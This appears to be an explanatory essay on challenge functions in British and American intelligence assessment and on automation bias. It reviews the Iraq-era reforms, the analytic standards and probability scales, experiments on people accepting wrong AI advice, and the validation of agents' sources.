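# Challenge functions and automation bias in intelligence analysis and decision making

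## The intelligence process, challenge functions and automation bias

Intelligence analysis turns information, much of it secret and nearly all of it incomplete, into judgements that a government can act on. Some of those judgements turn out wrong, so governments assign particular people to question them before anyone relies on them. A challenge function is a person, unit or procedure assigned to question a source, a tool's output, a judgement or a decision.

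Software now does much of the sorting, translating and counting that comes before a judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Challengers can have this bias too, so anyone designing a challenge function must account for it.

### One report from tasking to decision

Suppose that ministers in London want to know whether a foreign country's army is about to seize a port just across the border. At the tasking stage, officials write this down as a question and give it a priority. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a group of senior officials who agree the government's main intelligence assessments, helps set those priorities.

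The agencies collect the intelligence. The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also known as MI6) has an agent in the army's supply branch who says that fuel is moving towards the border. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, intercepts phone calls between truck drivers. Before anyone weighs what the agent said, SIS officers carry out source validation, which means checking who the report comes from, what access he has and how reliable he has been. The Independent's *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004), an edited version of Lord Butler's official review of the intelligence before the Iraq war, lists questions for this step, such as whether the informant could be inventing things, working under enemy control or hoping for money.

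GCHQ now holds more calls than its linguists could listen to. A program transcribes and translates them and ranks them by likely interest. This is triage, the sorting by machine or by hand that decides which collected material an analyst sees. A second program counts 140 fuel trucks in satellite photographs, up from 20 a fortnight earlier. Linguists, imagery specialists and engineers handle the material at this processing stage and pass on AI-enriched intelligence, meaning intelligence derived wholly or partly from machine learning or generative AI.

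An all-source analyst then uses the agent's report, the top-ranked calls, the truck count, embassy telegrams and the local newspapers to write an all-source assessment, a judgement that combines every available kind of intelligence and open information. She may work in the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), the Cabinet Office body that supports the JIC, or in Defence Intelligence at the Ministry of Defence. Her manager checks the draft, other departments argue over it, and the JIC may approve it.

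Dissemination is the delivery of the finished paper to its readers. The Foreign Secretary reads it before a meeting of the National Security Council, where ministers decide whether to evacuate the embassy. Everyone with real influence over that decision is a strategic decision maker, meaning an official, minister or commander whose choice materially affects a national security outcome.

In practice, the stages can overlap. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study that the JIO and GCHQ commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute, describe four stages because they treat processing as part of assessment. They say all four can run at once, with constant communication between them. For example, an analyst may request another satellite pass while GCHQ is still translating last week's calls and a minister is asking a new question.

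Errors can spread through this loop. Suppose the counting program mistakes water tankers for fuel trucks. GCHQ hears of a fuel build-up and targets more drivers, engineers retune the triage program to rank calls about trucks higher, and the analyst soon has several streams of evidence that seem to agree. Hughes and colleagues warn of a similar loop, in which a biased model influences the collection of similarly biased data and then gives its own predictions higher confidence scores.

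### Challenge, review and assurance

Challenge could mean the JIO asking a colleague from outside the analyst's team to argue that the army is only holding its yearly exercise, and to look for evidence on that side. Devil's advocate units, which argue the contrary case as a standing duty, are a specialised form of challenge. Review is more routine. A line manager or editor checks the draft against set standards before it moves on, and sends it back if a key sentence has no reference. Assurance is evidence, from testing and records, that a source, tool or process is fit for its use. For the counting program, it might be test results on photographs that people had already counted by eye, with separate error rates for haze and for vehicles that look like fuel trucks.

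A draft can pass review because its references are all in order, even if its count of trucks is wrong. Good test results do not settle whether the trucks mean war. Without test results, a challenger can say only that the figure looks high, which an analyst with a deadline will find easy to dismiss.

Three more terms describe what can help or hinder these checks. Accreditation is formal approval that an AI system meets minimum requirements for a class of uses. Because the approval applies to the whole class, a program accredited for counting vehicles may not have been tested on photographs of this coast. Provenance is the record of where a statement came from and which people and tools altered it. If the draft reads only "140 fuel trucks are near the border", the manager cannot tell that a program did the counting and has no reason to ask for its error rate. Dependence between layers is how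 much more likely one check is to miss an error because an earlier check missed it. For example, the manager may examine the figure less closely because the imagery specialists let it through.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. For example, the analyst writes that 140 fuel trucks are at the border when 90 of them carry water. An omission error is missing something because the automation did not flag it. Suppose a driver told his wife on the phone that the convoy was going home on Friday, but he spoke a dialect that the translation program handles badly. The call ranked near the bottom, and nobody played it. Omission errors are probably harder to challenge, because the draft contains no sentence about the call for anyone to dispute.

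The phrase "more than its accuracy warrants" matters in the definition because nobody can recheck everything. An analyst who relies on a program that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes accept a wrong answer without having been careless. Before calling that reliance bias, one has to know how reliable the program is on this kind of material and how much time and effort a check would have taken.

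People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting automated advice that is right or more reliable than the alternative. Hughes and colleagues give the example of decision makers who disregard one AI system because a different one has just failed in public. They also argue that refusing to use AI would make analysts miss patterns in volumes of data that no human team could read. A challenge function should therefore do more than make people suspicious of machines.

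Subject knowledge seems to be a weak defence against automation bias. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences, and warn that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Drivers and pilots tend to find out quickly when the machine was wrong. Intelligence analysts get much less of this correction, because they may wait months to learn whether a judgement was right, or never learn.

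Analysts had biases long before they had software. Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking, interpreting and remembering information in ways that favour what one already believes. Anchoring is leaning too heavily on one initial piece of information. To separate these from automation bias, change one thing about the truck count and ask what the analyst would do:

- With confirmation bias, she accepts 140 because she already expects an invasion. She would have queried a count of 20.
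- With anchoring, 140 sticks because it came first. It would have stuck just as firmly if a colleague had counted by eye.
- With automation bias, she accepts 140 because a program produced it, and would have accepted 20 as readily. She would have questioned the same figure from a colleague with the same record of accuracy.

In practice, the biases can reinforce one another. Hughes and colleagues point out that an AI tool may return the expected, convenient answer so fast that analysts pay less attention to other sources. They also imagine an early AI-enriched report of an imminent attack that continues to influence ministers after human analysts have lowered their estimate of the risk. Because the anchor in that case came from a machine, a challenger would have to address anchoring and automation bias together.

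### How challenge became a formal duty

The British emphasis on challenge comes from the Iraq war. In September 2002 the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons with the JIC as its acknowledged author, and in March 2003 Britain joined the American-led invasion. Lord Butler's review, published in July 2004, concluded that Iraq had not had significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons fit for use, and perhaps had none. According to the extracts printed in The Independent, the JIC's assessments warned readers that parts of the picture rested on limited intelligence, but the dossier did not make those warnings clear. For example, the dossier omitted that some aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy would need substantial re-engineering before they could be used in a gas centrifuge for a nuclear programme.

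Butler also found weaknesses in how SIS validated its sources. He found that strict rules on who could see sensitive material kept one significant report from specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff, who therefore had no chance to object. Senior managers judged the report's importance themselves.

The UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) set out the remedies. A new team among the officials who draft for the JIC would provide "a standing internal review and challenge function". A team responsible for both review and challenge can easily spend its time on review, the more routine job. Minutes would record minority views, and where the JIC could not agree, its chairman would note the dissent on the paper itself. The government also created a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis, now the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA),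 to advise on methods and develop training. According to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, PHIA heads a profession of over 1,700 analysts.

Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry reported in 2016, twelve years after Butler. Presenting its findings, Chilcot said that the flawed intelligence and assessments behind the policy "were not challenged and they should have been" (quoted in Fortune, 2016). The inquiry's lessons apply to ministers as well as analysts. Chilcot and his colleagues wanted responsibility for assessing intelligence kept separate from responsibility for arguing for a policy. They warned that constantly repeating received wisdom can lead people to treat supposition as certainty without noticing. For operations after a conflict, they wanted ministers, senior officials and experts all to challenge the plans. Daniel Thornton, writing for the Institute for Government, a London think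 tank, highlights the finding that eleven decisions should have gone to a Cabinet committee or group of ministers, partly so that ministers could challenge them.

The UK's *Government response to the Committee's Tenth Report of Session 2016–17* (2018) assured MPs that ministers would no longer send troops into a planned combat operation unless the National Security Council had first held a "full and challenging discussion" of it. This is the government's own account of its practice, and a record of cases in which challenge had changed a decision would be better evidence.

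The US Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004, after the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons. The act created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies and required it to make someone responsible for the objectivity and tradecraft of finished intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007, sets out the details. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has since had technical amendments, including one that requires annual training in the standards.

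Directive 203 requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine tradecraft standards. The standard closest to a challenge function requires analysts to identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is great or an unlikely event would have a large impact. Agencies must also evaluate their finished products against the standards. Analysts who suspect bias or political pressure can go to an independent ombuds at ODNI, normally after trying their own agency's procedures. Much of the responsibility for challenging a judgment still falls on the analyst writing the paper, who can comply by adding a paragraph on an alternative that nobody argued for.

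### The British standards and the language of probability

Britain's equivalent is the Common Analytical Standards, which apply to everyone in the profession who does all-source work, according to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*. The current text, which PHIA (2025) published on 24 March, has eight headings.

| Standard | What analysts must do |
|---|---|
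| Independent | Resist pressure to shape a finding to a policy or an agenda |
| Clear | Separate information from assumption, and explain changes from earlier judgements |
| Comprehensive | Use all available and relevant sources, and identify critical gaps |
| Auditable | Keep a fully referenced version, including evidence that contradicts the judgement |
| Relevant | Answer the question the customer asked |
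| Rigorous | Compare differing hypotheses and record having done so |
| Objective | Examine their own assumptions, and make judgements that events could prove wrong |
| Timely | Deliver while the customer can still use the product |

AI tools bring these standards into conflict. Hughes and colleagues argue that not using AI risks breaching the requirement to be comprehensive. Yet an opaque model makes a judgement harder to audit, and checking the model's output by hand can use up the time it saved.

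Analysts use the Probability Yardstick to show readers how much doubt remains. It ties each word for likelihood to a range of percentages. According to the UK government, Defence Intelligence developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s. The current version appears in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and PHIA had listed no update to that guidance by June 2026. Directive 203 has its own scale, with different boundaries.

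| British term | British range | American term | American range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40 to under 50% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
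| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95 to under 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

An event with a 42% chance is therefore a "realistic possibility" in British assessments and "unlikely" in American ones, so one ally could misread the other's papers.

The second device is the analytical confidence rating of High, Moderate or Low. It describes how sound and stable the basis for the judgement is. Analysts arrive at it by scoring the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. A short statement then explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. For the port, the result might read:

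> The army is likely to try to seize the port before 30 September. Analytical confidence is low because the judgement depends heavily on one agent and on an automated truck count that no imagery specialist has checked. A manual count would raise confidence.

"Likely" means a chance of roughly 55 to 75%. The Low confidence rating is a warning to the Foreign Secretary that a single new fact, such as the discovery that most of the trucks carry water, could change this estimate a lot. With a High rating, "likely" would mean the same range, but ministers could expect the estimate to change less. Directive 203 forbids American analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

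AI adds another number, which readers can mistake for the probability of an attack or for a rating of the evidence for one. The counting program may attach a score, such as 0.93, to each truck it marks. At best, that score is the chance that the object is a fuel truck, if the image resembles the program's training photographs. An analyst still has to work out how likely an attack is and how strong the evidence for it is.

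Neither the Common Analytical Standards nor Directive 203 mentions AI, though their general rules on sources and methods cover it by implication. In March 2026, ODNI was still developing a more specific policy framework for AI and accompanying standards, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

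## Why people accept wrong advice from machines, and how often

People usually come to rely too much on a machine through a series of choices that each look sensible, and seldom by deciding to trust it blindly. The linguist who checks a program's translations of the truck drivers' calls could start to rely on it too much in this way.

The program translates 300 calls a day, and she has time to listen to only 40 of them, so she has to accept most translations without checking them against the original, whatever she thinks of the program. The paper *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* links over-reliance to limited attention and warns about repetitive tasks, pressure and fatigue.

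The program also builds up a good record. For three weeks, every translation she checks is right, and she reasonably concludes that checking rarely finds anything. Each check takes ten minutes, and her manager can see the backlog of calls but not the errors she prevents. She cuts down to 20 checks a day, and then checks only the translations that read oddly, so she misses mistranslations that read fluently.

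Responsibility also seems to be shared, because engineers tested the program, someone senior approved it, and an all-source analyst will read the linguist's translation. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a similar pattern among clinicians, who accept a system's guidance, stop looking for confirming evidence and perhaps transfer responsibility for the decision to the machine. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system classifies a case as normal. For the linguist, the equivalent is a call that the triage program has ranked as uninteresting.

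Researchers first studied this pattern in aviation. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automated output as a mental shortcut that replaces careful searching. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the idea with a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect monitoring aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events the aid did not announce and followed its wrong recommendations, which other, fully reliable instruments contradicted. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, quotes Skitka and her colleagues' view that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information".

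In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought this work together with research on complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a machine that usually works. They explained automation bias and complacency as problems of attention and found both in experts and novices. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, which matters for any government hoping to solve the problem through training.

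In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing mistakes that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Complex tasks and interruptions had no effect on either error, though the researchers had expected them to make both more common. Being busy may therefore matter less than the attention theory implies. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, which shows why people rely on such software.

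### Why a more accurate tool can leave its user worse at catching errors

David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported in a 2016 review that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, infer from this that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely. The review's comparison supports a slightly narrower conclusion, because people using the variable system may have stayed alert after recently seeing it fail, and a steadily mediocre system might not have had the same effect.

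Still, the linguist's work suggests why the machine's accuracy would matter. If each check takes her ten minutes and one translation in ten is wrong, she finds an error about every 100 minutes. If one in 100 is wrong, she has to listen for nearly 17 hours to find one, which few people would keep doing and few managers would require.

Whether a better tool leaves fewer mistakes in the finished product depends on its error rate, *e*, and on the share of its errors that the user catches, *c*. The share of outputs that are still wrong after checking is *e* × (1 − *c*). Here is an invented example for 1,000 translations:

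| Program | Wrong translations | Share the linguist catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Modest upgrade | 50 | 10% | 45 |
| Large upgrade | 10 | 10% | 9 |

With the modest upgrade, the program makes half as many errors, but slightly more errors reach the analyst than before. The large upgrade is worth having even though the linguist catches almost none of the remaining errors. An organisation that measures only the program's error rate could not tell these two cases apart.

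The average also doesn't show when the errors occur. Suppose a unit from another province replaces the drivers' unit, and its dialect was rare in the program's training data. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may keep making confident predictions about unfamiliar material, while a busy user no longer considers alternatives. The linguist had good reason to trust the program with the old unit, but she has no sign that this reason no longer applies.

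### What a little knowledge of AI does

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Britain, the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were hidden.

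In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They also told participants whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and they randomised whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch.

The experimenters also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. According to their statistical model, people with the least background switched after AI advice 20% of the time, those with a middling background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. If they are right, a one-hour introduction to AI could make an analyst rely on it more than no introduction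 would.

That conclusion needs some caution because switching is not an error when the advice is right, so the curve measures reliance and only indirectly over-reliance. A second result is more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of consequential switches that went from wrong to right was about 50% for those with little AI background, no better than chance, and nearly 70% for those with a lot. But people were not assigned their AI backgrounds, so those who had one may have differed in other ways. There were also few people at the top of the scale, as only 25 out of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

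Participants in the experiment also did not consistently defer more to machines than to people. They switched more often for a human than for an algorithm when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but more often for the algorithm when testing was described as still under way. Some of what researchers measure as automation bias is probably a readiness to take advice from anyone who sounds qualified.

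### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the nine-country experiment who had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
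|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Model's estimate for wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the trials counted, including those in which the AI advice was right. The last row is more useful to a challenger because it covers only trials in which the advice was wrong. Cadets switched to the wrong advice in about one in 12 of these trials (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%), and civilians did so in nearly one in five (15.0 to 21.3%). The two intervals do not overlap.

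The paper describes the totals in the table as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they may also include trials in which it agreed. AI advice appeared in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 702 civilians with five easier rounds each should have received it about 1,560 times, counting the times it agreed with them. For the cadets the figure would be about 524. Both are very close to the totals in the table. Some of the "rejections" of correct advice may therefore come from people who were already right and had nothing to change. If so, the study overstates algorithm aversion and understates how often wrong advice led people to abandon a right answer. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves, not because they distrusted the algorithm.

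The difference between cadets and civilians on wrong advice looks real, but its cause is uncertain. The study's preferred explanation is military education and exposure to AI, though it acknowledges that this is unproven. Cadets were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for civilians. They were also more sceptical of AI. Civilians tended to agree that AI is more accurate than humans, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, but the model can't adjust for other ways in which people admitted to West Point differ from civilians. The civilians also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot.

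The study does not refute Parasuraman and Manzey on training, because it did not randomly assign some cadets to be trained and others not. It also does not reproduce the nine-country curve. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, but the model tested only for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a peak at intermediate levels.

Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, 8.5% of the time compared with 4.6%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. Young civilians barely responded to either detail. The cadets, at least, seem to have used the information about testing they were given, which is what a government needs readers of its test results to do.

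The experiment could not measure omission errors, because every participant judged the aircraft before seeing any advice. In intelligence triage, the program ranks the calls first, and the analyst never forms an opinion about the ones near the bottom.

### Language models and the disappearance of "I don't know"

Aircraft identification is a choice between two answers. A language model gives a fluent explanation with its answer, and two sets of experiments from 2026 suggest that people find this hard to resist.

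*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 participants. Each person tried seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short rationale.

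In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when its answers were right and 31.5% when they were wrong. They opened the chat on roughly half the puzzles, and when they received a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

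Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% figure probably exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the intuitive one, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some of those who gave the chatbot's answer would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better estimate of the harm from wrong advice. However, it is an average over everyone with access to the chatbot, including people who never opened the chat.

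The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They were no more likely to follow wrong advice than people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%), but the time limit made it harder for them to find the right answer themselves. Across Shaw and Nave's pooled experiments, when people under time pressure consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time. In another 13.8% of cases, they rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong. An analyst with a deadline may correctly doubt a machine's output but have no time to work out the right answer.

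In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, which suggests they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Intelligence analysts rarely get immediate feedback on whether their judgments were right.

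The other set of experiments used money without feedback, which gives some indication of whether the money or the feedback produced the effect. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. They chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

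Participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with AI available. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions without payment, people without AI answered correctly 27.5% of the time and people with AI 9.2% of the time, so some people with AI must have given up an answer they knew or could have reached. Where the experimenters measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 30 without AI and 76 with it.

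Payment helped a little. In the third study, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before each question. Those with AI declined more questions, up from 2% to 8%, and their correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same payments. Much of the improvement in the puzzles probably came from feedback, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite a 2000 study in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced commission errors, which fits the idea that people accept wrong advice partly because they share responsibility with the machine.

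Their last experiment is the closest to office software. The AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, and the share of questions that participants declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. An analyst sometimes has to write that the evidence does not support a judgement. If a drafting tool always supplies one, she may never ask whether she knows enough to make it.

Marcoccia and colleagues used trivial questions and a model that was almost always wrong. They have not tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much. Under the accuracy paradox, a usually reliable model could make people even less willing to withhold an answer, though they would also have better reason to give one.

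### How far these results apply to intelligence analysts

None of these experiments tested working intelligence analysts. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say their experiment provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but their participants were cadets who were not yet officers.

Doctors are probably the best available substitute for intelligence analysts, since they are also trained to interpret ambiguous evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside category suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

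| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The system was simulated and had a high error rate for a medical product, so the figures do not predict what happens in a hospital. Some evidence does come from real care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drugs. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which physicians' diagnostic reasoning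 showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice.

These results make it hard to believe that analysts are immune to automation bias, but they are a much weaker guide to how often an analyst would accept a wrong output. The rates above range from 8% among cadets to about 80% among people who had chosen to open a chatbot, partly because the studies count different things. The cadets' rate may also be lower because they committed to an answer before they saw any advice, but no experiment here varied that order while keeping the task the same.

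Analysts might do better than students because their profession teaches them to doubt sources and because colleagues read their drafts. They might do worse because a cadet could compare the wing shape with a guide in a few seconds, while an analyst cannot look up whether a general intends to seize a port. I expect the direction of these findings to hold for analysts, but I would not use any of the percentages in a risk assessment.

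### Causes in the user, the design and the organisation

The experiments isolate one person and one piece of advice, but accidents usually have a longer history. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues divide the causes of automation bias among the user, the technical design and the organisation.

Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision, shows how users can come to trust a machine too much. In 2016 Tesla's president wrote that he had grown so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. American safety regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. Drivers had come to believe the system could do more than it could. An analyst makes the same mistake if she assumes that a program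 accredited for counting vehicles can tell a fuel truck from a water tanker.

Poor design can lead even people who know a system well to make mistakes. When ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot shut off and the crew's responses stalled the aircraft. The cockpit systems produced so many alerts that the pilots struggled to recognise the stall. CSET's researchers also suggest that years of dependable automation may have eroded the pilots' flying skills. For the truck count, a design fault could be as small as a screen that shows "140" in large type when the error rate is in a separate manual.

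The clearest evidence that organisations influence automation bias comes from two American air defence systems with similar automatic functions. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for its Patriot missiles, and critics said that training relied on rote drills. In 2003 Patriot units were involved in three friendly fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. In some of these incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, where the operator's approval was supposed to be a check, but the operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target.

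The Navy taught crews of its AEGIS system to rely on human judgement. This culture of doubting the machine did not stop the crew of the USS Vincennes from rejecting correct information from AEGIS in 1988. The system showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, already fighting Iranian ships, reported a military aircraft descending. They shot down the aircraft, an Iranian airliner, and killed nearly 300 people.

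These are case studies of disasters, so they cannot show how much each cause contributes to ordinary errors, but they help explain why warning individual users is often not enough. If an intelligence agency rewards its linguists for the number of reports they clear each day, a linguist who knows the research on automation bias still has 300 calls to handle and time to check only 40 of them.

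## Collection: checking sources and what automated filters discard

The 300 calls a day that reach the linguist are a small part of what GCHQ intercepts. Suppose it intercepts a million calls a month near the border, and its triage program passes 10,000 and discards the rest. A challenger at this stage has to keep out false reports, as agencies have long tried to do, and also find out which true reports the automated filters have discarded.

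### What comes in and what machines do to it

Lord Butler's review for the UK government describes three main kinds of secret collection: agents' reports, intercepted communications and imagery. The first two can cover almost any subject because they come from people. Imagery mostly shows objects, although an infra-red photograph can sometimes show where something stood before it was moved. Specialised sensors can also detect radiation from nuclear material or the heat of a missile test. Open sources, such as newspapers, company records and social media, provide far more material than any of these.

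Machines now handle much of this before an analyst does. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2020 review by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, that included translation, speaker identification, object recognition and the filtering of bulk collection among its priorities for AI. The last column below gives invented examples of what such programs might lose.

| Material | What a machine may do | What the analyst may never see |
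|---|---|---|
| Agents' reports | Translate, match names with older files | An earlier report under another spelling |
| Intercepted calls | Identify speakers, transcribe, translate, rank | A call in a dialect the program handles badly |
| Imagery | Detect and count objects, select frames that changed | A truck under netting |
| Open sources | Gather, translate, remove duplicates, rank | A local post with eleven readers |

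The losses accumulate from one program to the next. Suppose speaker identification picks out 95% of the relevant calls, translation leaves 90% of those intelligible, and the ranking puts 80% of the remainder above the cut-off. Only about 68% of the relevant calls reach the linguist (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80), although no program loses more than 20% of the relevant calls it receives.

The typical error at this stage is therefore an omission error. If a program wrongly flags a call, someone hears it and can reject it, but later reviewers can't make up for a wrongly discarded call by being more sceptical, because they work only from the calls that got through.

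Later events may not reveal what the filter missed either. If the army goes home on Friday, the analyst will learn that her judgement was wrong, but probably not that a driver had told his wife on Tuesday that it would. Someone with access to the discarded material has to check the filter, and the agency has to keep that material long enough for the check, as far as the law allows.

### Who should check an agent's report

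Butler thought that imagery and intercepts seldom need validation beyond some alertness to deception. Agents' reports always need it, because they arrive second-hand at best. The agent's case officer, the official who handles him, interprets and often translates what he says, and the agent may have heard it from a friend. Validation has to check whether each person in the chain quoted the last one correctly, whether the original informant could have known what he reported, and whether he understood it. Someone in the army's supply branch, for example, may know exactly how much fuel has moved but not why.

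Usually only the agency that collected a report can check its source. Butler therefore wanted the agency's process to include "a separate auditing element" that would judge a case regardless of how valuable the intelligence seemed.

Checking is kept separate from running agents partly because case officers grow loyal to their agents. A former senior SIS officer interviewed for *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery* (Davies, 2005) said this loyalty tends to make poor sources look like good ones. Case officers' careers also benefit when their agents produce intelligence. But the same officer said that checkers who worked beside the operational team knew the agents better and were more alert to fabrication. Checkers should therefore probably be managed and promoted separately from the operational team but keep full access to the file.

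The *Annual Report 2017* of IPCO, which oversees the agencies' use of intrusive powers, describes a similar separation at MI5, the domestic security service. An operational security officer independent of the handler reviews each agent's case. However, the passage concerns the agent's welfare, so it is not evidence that anyone independent checked whether the agent's reports were true.

### What Butler found about the Iraqi sources

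After the invasion, SIS went back to its sources on Iraqi chemical and biological weapons. Its main sources had supplied about three-quarters of the reports it circulated on those subjects in 2002, and two of them, whom Butler calls dominant, had supplied about two-thirds.

| Source | What he reported | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| First dominant source | Accurate on some issues, but hearsay on weapons stocks | SIS still trusted what he knew directly |
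| Second dominant source | Claims from a new sub-source about weapons production | SIS came to have serious doubts about the sub-source |
| Two other main sources | A less worrying picture of Iraq's weapons | SIS still considered both reliable |
| A new source "on trial" | Current production of chemical and biological agents | SIS withdrew his reports in July 2003 |
| A refugee, known as Curveball, whom a foreign service handled | Mobile facilities for making biological agents | Butler found the reports of recent production seriously flawed |

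The two sources who kept their standing throughout had also given the least alarming reports. Two sources are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if an agency under pressure to find weapons had checked alarming reports less strictly. Butler did find that SIS gave untried agents more credence than usual because sources were scarce and the need for intelligence was urgent. He also blamed long reporting chains and requests for reliable agents to report on subjects outside their knowledge. He did not think that over-reliance on exiles and dissidents was a major cause.

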